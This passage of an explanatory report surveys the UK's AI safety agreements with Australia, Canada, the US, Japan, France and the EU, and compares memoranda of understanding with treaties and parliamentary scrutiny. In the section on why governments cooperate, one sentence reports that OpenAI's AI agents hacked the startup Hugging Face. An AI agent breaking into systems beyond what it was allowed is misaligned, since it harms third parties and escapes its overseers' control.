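# Ministerial talks on AI safety between the UK and Australia, Japan, France, the United States, the EU and Canada

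## Who takes part and what counts as ministerial dialogue

Since 2023 British ministers have discussed the safety of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) with the governments of Australia, Canada, France, Japan and the United States, and with the European Commission, the EU's executive. These discussions take place through visits, calls, joint statements, memoranda and periodic councils. AI safety here means preventing serious harm from AI systems, whether from misuse or from behaviour their developers did not intend. Since early 2025 British governments have mostly used the term AI "security" instead and put more weight on crime and national security, though much of the work is the same.

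The talks are six separate relationships with no common secretariat, treaty or calendar, and an agreement between Britain and one partner does not change its arrangements with the others. For example, Britain and Canada renewed their partnership when Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, visited London on 13 October 2026, according to Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Canada and the United Kingdom Renew Their Partnership on Artificial Intelligence Security* (2026), but the renewal placed no new obligations on Japan or France.

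### Why governments discuss AI safety

Only a few companies, most of them American, build frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* describes the United States and China as the two nations leading the race. UA.News' *EU ministers call for global AI safety pact* reports that Germany's digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, acknowledged on 1 December 2026 that Europe still has to catch up. So a British minister who wants to know what a new model can do is usually asking about a product made by a company in another country's jurisdiction. Access to that product is also uncertain. The Straits Times' *Burnham picks Narayan as first British AI minister to attend Cabinet*, from July 2026, mentions the US government's willingness to cut off foreign access to the most advanced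 models, which has strengthened French and German calls to rely less on Silicon Valley.

The harm can also occur far from the company. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents (programs that carry out tasks with little supervision) had hacked the AI startup Hugging Face. Solomon raised such cases with foreign ministers and OpenAI's chief executive, according to Narcity's *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization*. Jiji Press reports in *G7 Ministers Vow Closer Cooperation on AI Safety* that observers have cited AI misuse as a factor in a sharp rise in unauthorised access to companies' computers in Japan. At Imperial College London in October, Kanishka Narayan, the British Minister for AI, argued that developers now distribute increasingly capable models openly, which makes it impossible for a country to isolate itself (Narayan, 2026, *Building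 a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*). This is probably the best reason for ministers to talk to each other, since no government can recall a model that people abroad have already downloaded. In November, six national leaders and ten AI companies similarly stated in the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026) that no state, company or international organisation can manage all the risks alone.

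Governments are also short of people who can test the models. An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or how it behaves, and few governments have the staff to run one on a frontier system. Britain's testing institute has over a hundred technical experts, by Narayan's count. Australian ministers call it world-leading, so a well-staffed institute has a little over a hundred people. Australia planned to open its own institute only in the first half of 2026. Pooling expertise makes sense under those conditions, and the governments say so. The Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026) pairs Canadian strength in research with British experience in testing, and the two sides will explore staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations.

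None of this commits anyone to common rules. In September 2026 President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejects any "globalist scheme" to control AI (Karadeglija, 2026, *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI*). Because the United States hosts most of the developers, its position makes a treaty harder to agree than separate, non-binding arrangements.

### Who speaks for each government

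Until July 2026, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which Rishi Sunak's government created in 2023, was responsible for the British side of the talks. Andy Burnham became prime minister on 20 July 2026 and broke up the department. The UK government's *Machinery of Government changes*, a fact sheet first published two days later, assigns AI strategy and the AI Security Institute to the Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister and coordinates the rest of government. The Department for Business and Trade became the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade (BIST), and telecoms and online safety went to the culture department. The Straits Times described the changes as a merger of DSIT into the business department, which is a fair summary for science policy but misleading for AI safety, because the institute and AI strategy moved to the Cabinet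 Office.

The Cabinet Office therefore leads. Narayan (2026) wrote to a parliamentary committee on 23 September 2026 as Minister of State at the Cabinet Office. The department alone published the renewed partnership with Canada and the announcement of a senior appointment at the institute, *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). Narayan was still publishing through the department on 3 December, when he announced trials of British AI tools in India in *British AI innovators team up with leading Indian tech firms* (2026).

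BIST keeps part of the work, and its division with the Cabinet Office is not entirely clear, so foreign officials may need to contact both departments. Narayan's October speech appeared under both departments' names. In November he agreed a statement on AI with Norway's digitalisation minister. The Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* makes BIST, rather than the Cabinet Office, responsible for the British share of the coordination.

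Most of the partners have an AI safety institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models and researches their risks, though some of the names have changed. Britain opened its AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute (UK AISI) in February 2025. In *AI Security Institute*, Kyle (2025), then technology secretary, linked its work to safeguarding national security and protecting citizens from crime. The US AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. Canadians sometimes use the same initials for the Canadian AI Safety Institute, which has kept its name, but below, CAISI always means the American centre. The group that links the national bodies began in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Charlton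 and Ayres note in *Australia and UK partner to strengthen AI safety and security* that Australia and the UK are both founding members.

The table pairs the British minister with his counterparts. Its last column gives the latest date on which a source places each person in the post.

| Government | Minister or commissioner | Department | Testing body | In post on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Kanishka Narayan, Minister for AI | Cabinet Office | AI Security Institute (UK AISI) | 3 December 2026, Cabinet Office |
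| Australia | Tim Ayres, Minister for Industry and Innovation and Minister for Science; Andrew Charlton, Assistant Minister for Science, Technology and the Digital Economy | Department of Industry, Science and Resources | Australian AI Safety Institute | Signing of the UK memorandum, July 2026 at the latest, Charlton and Ayres |
| Canada | Evan Solomon, Minister of Artificial Intelligence and Digital Innovation | Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada | Canadian AI Safety Institute | 13 October 2026, Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada |
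| France | Anne Le Hénanff, minister for digital technologies | Ministry of the Economy and Finance | INESIA, the national institute for AI evaluation and security | 1 December 2026, UA.News |
| Japan | Hisayuki Fujii, internal affairs minister | Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications | Japan AI Safety Institute | 20 October 2026, Jiji Press |
| United States | Howard Lutnick, Secretary of Commerce | Department of Commerce | CAISI | June 2025, when he announced CAISI's new name |
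| European Union | Henna Virkkunen, Executive Vice-President for Tech Sovereignty | European Commission, communications networks and technology directorate | European AI Office | 1 December 2026, UA.News |

The American entry is well over a year older than most of the others and deserves more caution. Japan's row is also a simplification, because the economy ministry and the Digital Agency share the work with Fujii's ministry. The fourth column lists different kinds of bodies. The European AI Office supervises companies under the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, while UK AISI has no enforcement powers.

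### What ministerial dialogue means

A ministerial dialogue is an exchange between governments in which ministers meet, speak, sign a text or issue a statement together. Ministers may sign a memorandum of understanding (MoU), which sets out what their governments intend to do but is not legally binding. They may instead publish a joint statement, usually unsigned, to announce shared positions or plans. Or they may set up a standing council, where they meet periodically under an agreed framework while officials work between meetings.

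Such exchanges can be bilateral (between two governments), plurilateral (among a small chosen group) or multilateral (open to all or most states). Narayan's November meeting with his Norwegian counterpart, Torgeir Micaelsen, was bilateral. The digital and technology ministers of the G7, a group of seven large advanced economies, held a plurilateral meeting online on 20 October 2026. The UN General Assembly is multilateral.

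Solomon convened ministers on 18 September 2026 to discuss AI safety, but the labels used for the group do not settle who took part. The Cabinet Office calls the ministers "like-minded", whereas Narcity reports that Solomon described a meeting with G20 ministers. The meeting was plurilateral under either description, but the G20 includes China and Russia, which diplomats seldom include among "like-minded" countries.

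The definition used here is wider than the governments' own tallies because it includes ministers who merely "speak". Jiji Press counts the October meeting as the first gathering of G7 digital ministers since May, yet Solomon said that he had talked with his G7 counterparts about a new AI safety body on 22 September. Both exchanges count here. Because the definition includes calls, which often leave no published text, any list of ministerial dialogues will be incomplete.

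Leaders' meetings do not count as ministerial dialogue. In September 2026 the prime ministers of Canada and Australia joined other leaders in a statement calling for stronger control of frontier AI. The Paris declaration two months later was also a text for national leaders, though companies signed it too. Unlike an AI minister, leaders can settle matters across a whole government, so their texts carry a different weight even when the wording is close to what ministers say.

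Talks between officials also do not count as ministerial dialogue. Australia and Canada have an MoU on AI safety, which the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources illustrates with photographs of a Canadian director-general and an Australian deputy secretary, both civil servants. The governments announced it during a visit by the Canadian prime minister, but that does not make the officials' work a ministerial exchange. Contact between institutes, such as two testing teams comparing methods, involves ministers even less, though it is often where the technical work happens.

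### Three hard cases

A council meeting attended only by junior ministers counts as ministerial dialogue, because a junior minister holds political office and speaks for the government, which an official, however senior, does not. A rule that admitted only senior ministers would also exclude the main British agreement with Australia, the MoU that Narayan signed with an Australian assistant minister. Narayan was then a Parliamentary Under-Secretary, the lowest of the three main ministerial ranks in Britain, a post he held from 7 September 2025 to 20 July 2026, according to Privacy Laws & Business' *DSIT scrapped and new AI minister appointed*. Oddly, the same rule would admit his next conversation on the same subject after his promotion. Rank doesn't decide whether an exchange is ministerial, but it does affect how much the exchange can deliver, since a junior minister usually needs a superior's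 consent to commit money.

The Australian MoU is also difficult to classify because ministers signed it but the institutes carry it out. Charlton and Ayres list shared information on capabilities and risks, joint research, and support for the institutes' network, none of which a minister will do in person. It is sensible to treat the signing as ministerial dialogue and the research that follows as cooperation between institutes under a ministerial mandate. The Australian–Canadian memorandum also provides for exchanges of information and joint research through the institutes. The two texts promise much the same work, but only the signing of the first counts as ministerial dialogue, because the definition depends on who took part and not on how much an exchange will produce.

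This report counts talks with the European Commission as ministerial, although they fit the term least well because the Commission is not a national government and its members are commissioners, not ministers. A commissioner is a political office-holder with a portfolio, and the Commission proposes EU laws and enforces some of them, including the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. Governments already treat the Commission as a peer in this field, because it signed the September leaders' statement alongside Australia, Canada, Norway and others, as reported in Information Age's *Albanese backs global push for tighter AI safeguards*. A meeting between Narayan and Virkkunen would therefore be bilateral, with the EU as one party.

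The Commission can offer the UK only limited cooperation because national security remains the responsibility of each member state under the EU treaties. The UK therefore has to deal directly with individual governments, such as those of France or Germany, on intelligence about AI-assisted attacks. The member states also do not always have a common position for the Commission to present. At the Brussels meeting of 1 December 2026, Hungary's technology minister was still urging the EU to speak with one voice and initiate an international agreement, according to UA.News. Le Hénanff also spoke there, as one EU minister among others. When she meets a British minister, she represents France, so the exchange counts as UK-France dialogue.

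### Main agreements by date

The list includes one leaders' text, the Seoul Declaration, because it covers all six partners at once.

- December 2022: the UK and Japan launch a Digital Partnership with a ministerial council.
- 29 February 2024: the UK and France announce a partnership between the British institute and Inria, France's national institute for computing research.
- 1 April 2024: the UK and the United States sign an MoU on AI safety.
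- May 2024: the UK and Canada announce their Science of AI Safety Partnership.
- 21 May 2024: leaders of the UK, the six partners and four other countries adopt the Seoul Declaration on AI.
- 2025: the UK and Canada sign a Growth and Innovation partnership, which the Cabinet Office counts among the foundations of the 2026 renewal.
- 18 September 2025: the UK and the United States conclude the Technology Prosperity Deal, an MoU that covers AI among other technologies.
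- Between September 2025 and July 2026: the UK and Australia sign their MoU on AI.
- 13 October 2026: the UK and Canada renew their partnership under the name of AI security.
- 20 October 2026: G7 digital and technology ministers agree to cooperate more closely on AI safety.

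## Memoranda and joint statements with the United States, Canada and Australia

The UK's agreements on AI safety with the United States, Canada and Australia are memoranda of understanding or joint statements, not treaties. This largely determines how much Parliament and the public learn about them and how easily a later government can drop them.

### How British practice separates a memorandum from a treaty

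A treaty creates duties under international law and an MoU does not, though the two can look very similar. In evidence to a parliamentary inquiry, published on the UK Parliament website, Jill Barrett told MPs that a treaty exists only if the parties intend it to be binding. The Foreign Office takes the same view. Under its 2013 guidance, quoted in Gautier's *'Memoranda of Understanding'*, an MoU records "commitments" in wording that shows the parties do not intend to be legally bound.

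Drafters therefore pick their words with some care. Hill (2024), in *'Good' or 'bad' practices on the types of provisions*, sets treaty terms beside their non-binding equivalents. Hill is a treaty lawyer and a consultant to the Foreign Office, and his pairs include these:

| In a treaty | In a memorandum |
|---|---|
| parties | participants |
| shall | will |
| agree | accept, approve, decide |
| obligations | commitments |
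| rights | benefits |
| article | paragraph |
| enter into force | come into effect |

"The participants will share information" describes a plan, while "the parties shall share information" would create a duty. Not every ally treats "will" this way. On a web page archived in 2008, the US State Department's Office of Treaty Affairs advised against using "will" in non-binding documents because it could cause confusion about what the participants intended. The British summary of the UK-US memorandum mostly uses "intend to", which does not suggest a binding commitment in either country.

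Gautier, who is Registrar of the International Court of Justice (ICJ) but wrote in a personal capacity, points out that courts decide whether a text is binding by looking at its actual terms and the circumstances in which governments adopted it, so vocabulary alone does not settle the question. In 1990 the foreign ministers of Qatar and Bahrain signed the minutes of a meeting. Bahrain's minister later said he had only recorded a political understanding, but in 1994 the ICJ held that the minutes were a binding agreement because the two men had signed a text recording commitments that their governments had accepted. By contrast, an arbitral tribunal decided in 2015 that a 2002 declaration by China and the Southeast Asian states was only a political document, even though foreign ministers had signed it and it called the signatories "Parties".

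Lawyers can reduce this risk by stating in the text that it creates no legal rights or obligations, and Hill gives several sample sentences. A court would be unlikely to treat an AI memorandum with such a sentence as a treaty, even if the drafters were careless elsewhere.

### What Parliament and the public learn

Before a British government ratifies a treaty, the Constitutional Reform and Governance Act 2010 normally requires it to lay the text before both Houses of Parliament for 21 sitting days. The House of Commons can delay ratification indefinitely by repeatedly voting against it, while the House of Lords can only make ministers explain why they are going ahead. This procedure does not apply to memoranda of understanding (MoUs). According to UK Parliament's *Scrutiny of international agreements*, ministers need not tell Parliament that an MoU exists, and MPs have no established way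 to debate one, although it can include significant financial commitments.

Peers and ministers have argued for years about whether this was always so. The Ponsonby Rule was the older convention under which governments showed treaties to Parliament before ratifying them. In 2022 the Foreign Office minister Amanda Milling told the Lords International Agreements Committee that no convention had ever required governments routinely to publish non-binding arrangements or submit them to scrutiny. The committee's spokesman replied that, whatever the status of the rule, the present position was unacceptable (Parallel Parliament, *Working Practices (International Agreements Committee Report) Debate*, 2022). In a written answer of 28 April 2026, Baroness Chapman, another Foreign Office minister, repeated the government's position that the rule did not apply to memoranda, which the government treats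 like other expressions of its policy (Parallel Parliament, *Treaties*, 2026).

The main objection is that ministers can avoid scrutiny by choosing the form of an agreement. Lord Goldsmith made this argument when he opened a debate in March 2026 (Parallel Parliament, *Treaty Scrutiny in Westminster (International Agreements Committee Report)*, 2026). He said that some agreements, including small technology deals, do not get the longer scrutiny given to free trade agreements. Lord Hannay added that governments frequently use memoranda to evade the statutory procedure. Chapman replied that memoranda are an extremely useful diplomatic tool and contain nothing particularly contentious (Parallel Parliament, *Treaty Scrutiny in Westminster (International Agreements Committee Report) Debate*, 2026). She also admitted that she did not know how many she had signed.

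Chapman's claim that memoranda are uncontentious is too broad. In April 2022 Britain used one to arrange the removal of asylum seekers to Rwanda. UK Parliament's *Significant concerns about UK-Rwanda asylum arrangement expressed by Lords committee* (2022) records the committee's complaint that the people affected could not enforce the memorandum's safeguards. The government later replaced it with a treaty. Memoranda on AI safety fit her claim much better, since they deal with research and information and nobody's personal rights depend on them. But Chapman also told peers that such instruments are not about new policy, which is hard to reconcile with an agreement under which two governments test AI models together for the first time.

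Seema Malhotra, a junior Foreign Office minister, told MPs on 27 May 2026 that any department can negotiate a memorandum and that the Foreign Office keeps no central record of them, according to another page of Parallel Parliament's *Treaties* (2026). The Foreign Secretary, by contrast, is responsible for concluding treaties even when another department leads the negotiations, according to the UK government's *UK Treaties*. A Commons committee asked for a public register of non-binding instruments, but the government rejected the idea as "impractical", according to UK Parliament's *Government rejects Committee's calls for increased parliamentary scrutiny of treaties*. Anyone who wants to know what Britain has promised its allies on AI therefore has to search through announcements, and the break-up of DSIT in July 2026 has probably made this harder.

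The UK government decides whether to publish a memorandum. Some are on its website in full, such as the *Memorandum of understanding on cooperation in the field of conflict resolution* with Qatar. Others stay confidential because of their content or because the other government prefers it. Chapman gave defence as an example in her April answer. For AI safety, the usual practice seems to be to publish a press release or a summary but not the text.

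An MoU can include a spending promise, but a partner could not sue to obtain the funds. Hill's sample clause lets either side withdraw on six months' written notice, but no court would enforce the notice period. The only consequence for a government that left the next day would be lost trust, though that can matter a great deal between close allies. The same informality makes memoranda quick to conclude. This is an advantage for a technology that changes every few months, since a treaty on testing methods might be out of date before Parliament had finished with it.

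### How a joint statement differs

Joint statements, like MoUs, normally have no legal force. *Australia's practice for concluding less-than-treaty status instruments*, guidance from the Australian foreign ministry (DFAT), lists both as non-binding. However, Gautier cites a 1978 case about a communiqué by the Greek and Turkish prime ministers, in which the International Court of Justice said it knew of no rule that prevents a joint communiqué from being an international agreement. The court found that this one did not give it jurisdiction.

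MoUs and joint statements differ more in practice. Officials write an MoU for the people who will carry out the work, so it usually has numbered paragraphs, a signature block, and clauses on amendment and notice. Ministers issue a joint statement mainly for the public. It rarely has a termination clause, because a government that changes its mind can stop acting on it. Governments can also keep an MoU secret, but secrecy would defeat the purpose of a joint statement.

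A signed memorandum should be somewhat more durable than a joint statement, because it gives officials on both sides a document to work from after the ministers have left. However, ministers do not always keep the two forms separate, and the British record with Canada shows the resulting confusion.

### The UK-US memorandum of April 2024

Michelle Donelan, then the British technology secretary, and Gina Raimondo, then the US commerce secretary, signed a memorandum on AI safety on 1 April 2024. Donelan had travelled to the United States for the signing. In her prepared remarks, Raimondo presented it as fulfilling a promise she had made at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park five months earlier. According to the US Department of Commerce, the partnership took effect immediately.

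The British government published a summary the next day, UK government's *Collaboration on the safety of AI* (2024), and the full memorandum does not appear to be public. According to the summary, the two institutes intend to develop an interoperable programme of work and approach to safety research, meaning that their methods should be compatible. Specifically, they intend to:

- develop a shared approach to evaluating models, including the methods, infrastructure and processes behind the tests;
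- carry out at least one joint test on a publicly accessible model;
- collaborate on technical research, both to advance scientific knowledge of frontier models and to help align policy on AI safety and security;
- explore exchanges of staff;
- share information across the whole range of their activities, in accordance with national laws, regulations and contracts.

The partners also remain committed to developing similar collaborations elsewhere and intend to work with other governments on international standards for safety testing and for the development, deployment and use of frontier models.

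Only the joint test has a numerical target, and it is modest. Because the model had to be publicly accessible, the institutes could meet the target without persuading a company to show them an unreleased system. The reference to contracts could narrow the broad promise to share information more than it first appears, because the most useful information about a new model often comes from its developer. If a developer gives one institute access to a model under a confidentiality agreement, that institute may be unable to pass on its findings, even if both governments want it to.

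Donelan informed the Commons of the memorandum on 16 April, fifteen days after the signing, and Viscount Camrose made the same statement in the Lords. Her statement, UK Parliament's *UK-US Partnership on AI safety research* (2024), repeats the five activities of the institutes almost word for word but makes a stronger claim about standards. The summary says the partners "intend to work with other governments" on them, while Donelan told MPs that the institutes "will work together to develop international standards". Neither version is binding, but an MP who read only the statement would have expected more than the summary supports. Donelan also said the institutes were already aligning their scientific approaches, so the memorandum partly formalised work already under way.

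A written statement is one of the usual ways for ministers to tell Parliament about a memorandum, and it gives MPs information but no vote. Parallel Parliament records Lord German's objection in the March 2026 debate that information is not scrutiny. The UK-US case supports his objection, because the partnership had already been running for two weeks when Donelan informed the House.

The summary does not cover cost, duration or withdrawal, so readers cannot tell from it whether either government must give notice before leaving, or what was meant to happen if one of the institutes changed its name and mission, as both did in 2025. The two governments addressed staff exchanges again in their technology deal of September 2025. The White House's *Memorandum of Understanding between the Government of the United States of America* lists the exchange of talent between the institutes among its aims.

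### Four agreements with Canada

#### Computing power, January 2024

The first agreement between the UK and Canada in this series was about computing power. The UK government's *UK-Canada cooperation in AI compute*, published on 31 January 2024, is a complete memorandum of eight short paragraphs between DSIT and its Canadian counterpart. "Compute" is the processing power, memory, storage and networking used to train and run large AI models. The memorandum does not mention safety institutes, but it is relevant to their work because testing models also requires compute.

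The departments chose four areas to work on. They would explore ways to give researchers and companies secure and affordable access to compute, look for ways to reduce the environmental impact of the infrastructure, examine joint research in fields such as climate and biomedicine, and share information on training skilled workers. They left decisions about resources and timing for later.

The memorandum's drafting is loose by the standards of Hill's list. The departments "commit to continue to collaborate" and "agree" that the memorandum carries no financial obligations and is not legally binding. "Agree" is a treaty word, but it does little harm here because the departments use it to say that they have not made a treaty. The text has no clause on duration, disputes or notice, and probably doesn't need one because it creates no binding obligations.

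#### The safety partnership, May 2024

On 20 May 2024 Donelan and the Canadian minister François-Philippe Champagne confirmed a partnership on the science of AI safety. The UK government's *UK-Canada science of AI safety partnership* (2024) is a joint statement with no signature block. It contains more definite promises than the compute memorandum, which looks more formal.

The governments said they would make arrangements for professional exchanges and secondments, in which one institute lends staff to the other. They would also create ways to share expertise to support testing, choose priorities for joint research, and share computing resources. The British institute would share its priority access to the AI Research Resource, Britain's public computing facility for AI researchers, with the Canadian institute for their joint research. This is the clearest promise of a resource in any of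 the British texts discussed here. The Canadian government had yet to announce the details of its institute when Britain made the offer.

The two institutes also intended to work with the American one on "systemic AI safety", which means protecting the institutions and services that come to depend on AI. They would support an international network of institutes and help produce future international scientific reports on AI risk. The governments would regularly exchange information on safety standards.

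The two countries treated the joint statement as a first step and left the details for later talks, which would include "working toward a Memorandum of Understanding on AI safety".

#### Montreal, December 2025

Canada and the United Kingdom signed a memorandum on 9 December 2025, but it covers digital government and the digital economy rather than AI safety. Solomon and Ian Murray, then the British minister for digital government and data, met in Montreal during a G7 ministerial meeting. According to the Government of Canada's *Canada and the United Kingdom strengthen ties on quantum and digital infrastructure* (2025), the ministers discussed AI safety, and the countries would continue to collaborate on it through their institutes. This describes existing work and adds no new promise.

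The title is strong evidence that this was not the memorandum promised in 2024. The same title appears in a Canadian briefing record from five days earlier, Employment and Social Development Canada's *Memorandum of Understanding between the Governments of Canada and the United Kingdom* (2025), which lists the document for a minister's signature. The UK government's *Stronger tech ties and international agreements on AI to modernise public services* presents the deal as a way to improve public services. The governments would share what had worked when they used AI in those services, and exchange digital tools and designs for cloud services.

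Murray's press release also covers a separate agreement between Britain's National Supercomputing Centre in Edinburgh and Canada's Digital Research Alliance. Experts from the two organisations will exchange ideas on how to build and run powerful computers for research, including AI research. This agreement is closer to the compute memorandum of January 2024 than the ministers' deal is, but it is about sharing expertise, and the press release contains no promise of computing time for the safety institutes.

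Canada signed memoranda with the EU and Germany around the time of the same meeting and announced none with the United States. Solomon denied that this meant "picking sides" between European regulation and the American approach, according to CFJC Today's *Canada wraps up G7 tech ministers' meeting after signing EU, U.K. deals* (2025). His denial is plausible in Britain's case, because exchanging experience with digital public services hardly commits Canada to anyone's AI rules.

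#### The renewal, October 2026

The renewal of 13 October 2026 returned to safety, now under the name of security. The Cabinet Office announcement sets out three areas of action:

- On standards, the countries will work on interoperable standards so that organisations can recognise and adopt good AI security practices, and will identify priorities for common international standards.
- On information, they will improve their arrangements for sharing it, and will use Five Eyes channels where appropriate for sensitive reporting. They will also share lessons on making their own societies and economies more resilient.
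- On technical work, they will establish regular exchanges about frontier capabilities, emerging risks and evaluation methods, and will explore staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations.

Five Eyes is the intelligence partnership of Britain, the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. Its secure channels are the most important addition to the 2024 statement, because two institutes could not send the most sensitive findings about an AI model, such as a new way to attack a power grid, by ordinary email. The channels already exist, so the governments do not have to build new ones. The disadvantage is that outsiders will see almost nothing of what passes through them.

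In other respects the renewal is weaker than the original. In 2024 the governments would "put measures in place" for secondments, but in 2026 they were still "exploring" staff exchanges. The announcement also omits the shared access to British computers. Both promises may have run into practical problems, or officials may have preferred more cautious language the second time. An account of what the first two years achieved would have answered the question, but the announcement does not include one.

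#### Did they sign the promised safety memorandum?

The UK and Canada probably have no memorandum on AI safety. The renewal would have been the natural place to mention one, but it lists the 2024 partnership and a 2025 growth and innovation partnership as its foundations and does not name a memorandum. The Canadian account of the Montreal meeting does not name one either, although it discusses the institutes' work.

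The Cabinet Office describes the 2024 partnership as "first announced" in one paragraph and as an "agreement first signed in 2024" in another, so ministers may have signed something that year without publishing it. The simplest explanation is loose drafting, since the May 2024 statement describes the memorandum as future work. But it is impossible to be certain while Britain has no public register and no duty to tell Parliament. Canada signed a safety memorandum with Australia in March 2026, and Australia published it in full, so Canadian officials had no objection in principle to signing or publishing this kind of document.

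### The UK-Australia memorandum of May 2026

Narayan and Andrew Charlton, the Australian assistant minister, signed their memorandum in Canberra on 25 May 2026. The UK government's *UK and Australia pact on fast-moving AI security risks*, issued before the ceremony, describes an arrangement between the two institutes to follow developments in frontier AI, share research findings, and develop international best practice for testing. It pays particular attention to how AI could help cyberattackers and strengthen defences against them. The agreement would also "open the door to staff exchanges", which is no firmer than the American or Canadian wording.

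Neither government appears to have published the memorandum itself. Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources published *Overview of the memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety and security* (2026), which lists much the same aims as Charlton and Ayres gave and does not mention staff exchanges. The department had released its memorandum with Canada in full eleven weeks earlier, so Australian policy alone does not explain the difference. Britain may have preferred to keep the text private, but neither government has given a reason.

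The Australian institute was still "currently being established" when the ministers signed, five weeks before the end of its planned opening period. Most of the expertise would therefore have to come from London at first, and if the institute had hired few people by May, it would have had few to exchange. Britain could also benefit, because an institute that adopts British testing methods from the start will produce results that Britain can use later. This is easier than reconciling two established sets of methods.

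### A memorandum clause by clause

The Department of Industry, Science and Resources published the *Memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety collaboration between Australia and Canada* on 5 March 2026. It has fifteen numbered parts and is the best available guide to what such a text contains, because it is public and complete. However, Britain did not sign it, and its clauses do not show what the British memoranda contain.

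Part 12 states that the memorandum creates no legally binding rights or obligations. The memorandum also uses standard phrases for a non-binding text, calling the two government departments "participants" that "have reached the following understanding". Part 11 requires the departments to resolve any disagreement about the memorandum's meaning by consultation, without referring it to courts, tribunals or other third parties.

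Under the memorandum, cooperation "may include" sharing information on risks and evaluations, work on standards, and joint research on deepfakes and other AI-generated content. It may also include research into better measurement and into safeguards for advanced systems, as well as staff exchanges. The departments do not have to do any of these things, but each "will" name the officials in charge within 30 days of the memorandum taking effect, and the two "will" draw up a joint workplan within 180 days. If the last official signed on the day of publication, these periods ended on 4 April and 1 September 2026. The memorandum does not require either department to publish the workplan.

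Each department bears its own costs, and neither should expect the other to spend more because of the memorandum. Secondments therefore have to come out of existing budgets, which is a serious limit for a small institute that has to manage for a year without the expert it lends abroad.

The departments treat material from each other as confidential. A department that intends to disclose it will "seek to provide reasonable notice" to the other, and must warn the recipient that the material is confidential. The rule does not cover information that is already public or that its owner has agreed to release. It also does not cover information that the receiving department already had, developed independently or properly received from someone else. Domestic law takes precedence throughout, so a department could not use the memorandum to refuse a disclosure that its own law required.

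Part 5 excludes classified, sensitive or protected information. In the British-Canadian renewal seven months later, by contrast, the governments named Five Eyes channels for sensitive reporting. Australia and Canada both belong to Five Eyes and can use those channels without the memorandum, so the exclusion may only mean that they share secret material by another route. But an evaluation that reveals a dangerous capability could quickly become classified, and the memorandum would then no longer cover it.

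The memorandum took effect on the date of the last signature and has no expiry date. The departments can amend it at any time by mutual written consent. Either can end it with at least six months' written notice, after which they consult about unfinished work. The departments don't have to review it by any set date, so it could remain formally in force for years after the work had stopped.

Helen Wilson, a deputy secretary, signed for Australia. Samir Chhabra signed for Canada on behalf of Alexandra Dostal, who is a senior official and the executive director of the Canadian institute.

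Most of the closing clauses are standard Australian drafting. The model memorandum in the DFAT guidance has nearly the same sentences on amendment, disputes, legal status and six months' notice. Australian agencies must send every non-binding agreement with a foreign government to DFAT's treaty lawyers before signature, who check it for words that might imply a legal duty. The UK-Australia memorandum should have gone through the same check, and Hill's British samples also include six months' notice. The UK-Australia memorandum's unpublished clauses on legal status and termination therefore probably resemble these.

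### Which promises outsiders can check

The easiest promises to check are those that should produce a document. The British and American institutes planned at least one joint test, and a published test report would confirm it took place. Britain and Canada promised to help with international scientific reports, and the reports' published lists of contributors can confirm that they did. They also promised to work toward a safety memorandum, which has not appeared. Joint research with Australia can be checked if the institutes publish papers together, and support for the institutes' network can be checked if it produces joint guidance.

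Checking other promises depends on records that governments could release but have no duty to. Records of who received computing time would show whether Canada has used Britain's AI Research Resource. An annual report could easily state the number of secondments, and the governments could confirm whether the Australian-Canadian workplan exists. MPs can ask ministers about each of these. A question about one secondment scheme is more likely to get a useful answer than one about every memorandum since 2024, like the question Malhotra answered.

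Information sharing appears in nearly every text and may well be the most valuable commitment, but it is the hardest to verify. The public record would look the same whether the institutes exchanged findings every day or hardly at all. A single meeting would fulfil a promise to "explore" something.

The table compares the texts in date order. For unpublished memoranda, the entries come from the government's summary or announcement.

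| Text | Signatories or ministers | Main verbs | Activities | Resources | Review date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK-Canada compute memorandum, January 2024 | DSIT and its Canadian counterpart | "commit", "agree" | Access to computing, sustainability, research, skills | No financial obligations; details left for later | None |
| UK-US memorandum, 1 April 2024 | Donelan and Raimondo | "intend to", "explore" | Shared evaluation methods, one or more joint tests, research, staff exchanges, information, standards | None in the summary | None in the summary |
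| UK-Canada safety statement, 20 May 2024 | Donelan and Champagne, without signature | "will", "intend", "working toward" | Secondments, research, standards, a future memorandum | Shared priority access to British computers | None |
| UK-Canada digital memorandum, 9 December 2025 | Murray and Solomon | "will" | Digital government, AI in public services | None in the announcements | None in the announcements |
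| Australia-Canada memorandum, March 2026 (not British) | Wilson, and Chhabra for Dostal | "may", "will", "seek to" | Information, standards, joint research, staff exchanges | Each side pays its own costs | None; workplan due within 180 days |
| UK-Australia memorandum, 25 May 2026 | Narayan and Charlton | "aim to", "will" | Information, joint research, testing practice, support for the network | None in the announcements | None in the announcements |
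| UK-Canada renewal, 13 October 2026 | Narayan and Solomon; no signature in the British announcement | "will", "exploring" | Standards, information through Five Eyes channels, technical exchanges | None in the British announcement | None in the British announcement |

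## Standing councils with Japan and other partners

A standing council sets a date for ministers to review two governments' joint work, which none of the texts that Britain has published with the United States, Canada or Australia does. The two governments agree a founding framework and divide its subject into broad areas, usually called pillars. Officials work on each pillar through calls, workshops and smaller dialogues. About once a year, ministers meet to review the results and publish a statement that gives officials their tasks until the next meeting.

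This should put some pressure on everyone involved, because a minister who promises a project one January knows that somebody will have to account for it the next. Britain's Digital Partnership with Japan is a good test, because the two governments published detailed statements almost exactly a year apart.

### The UK-Japan Digital Partnership

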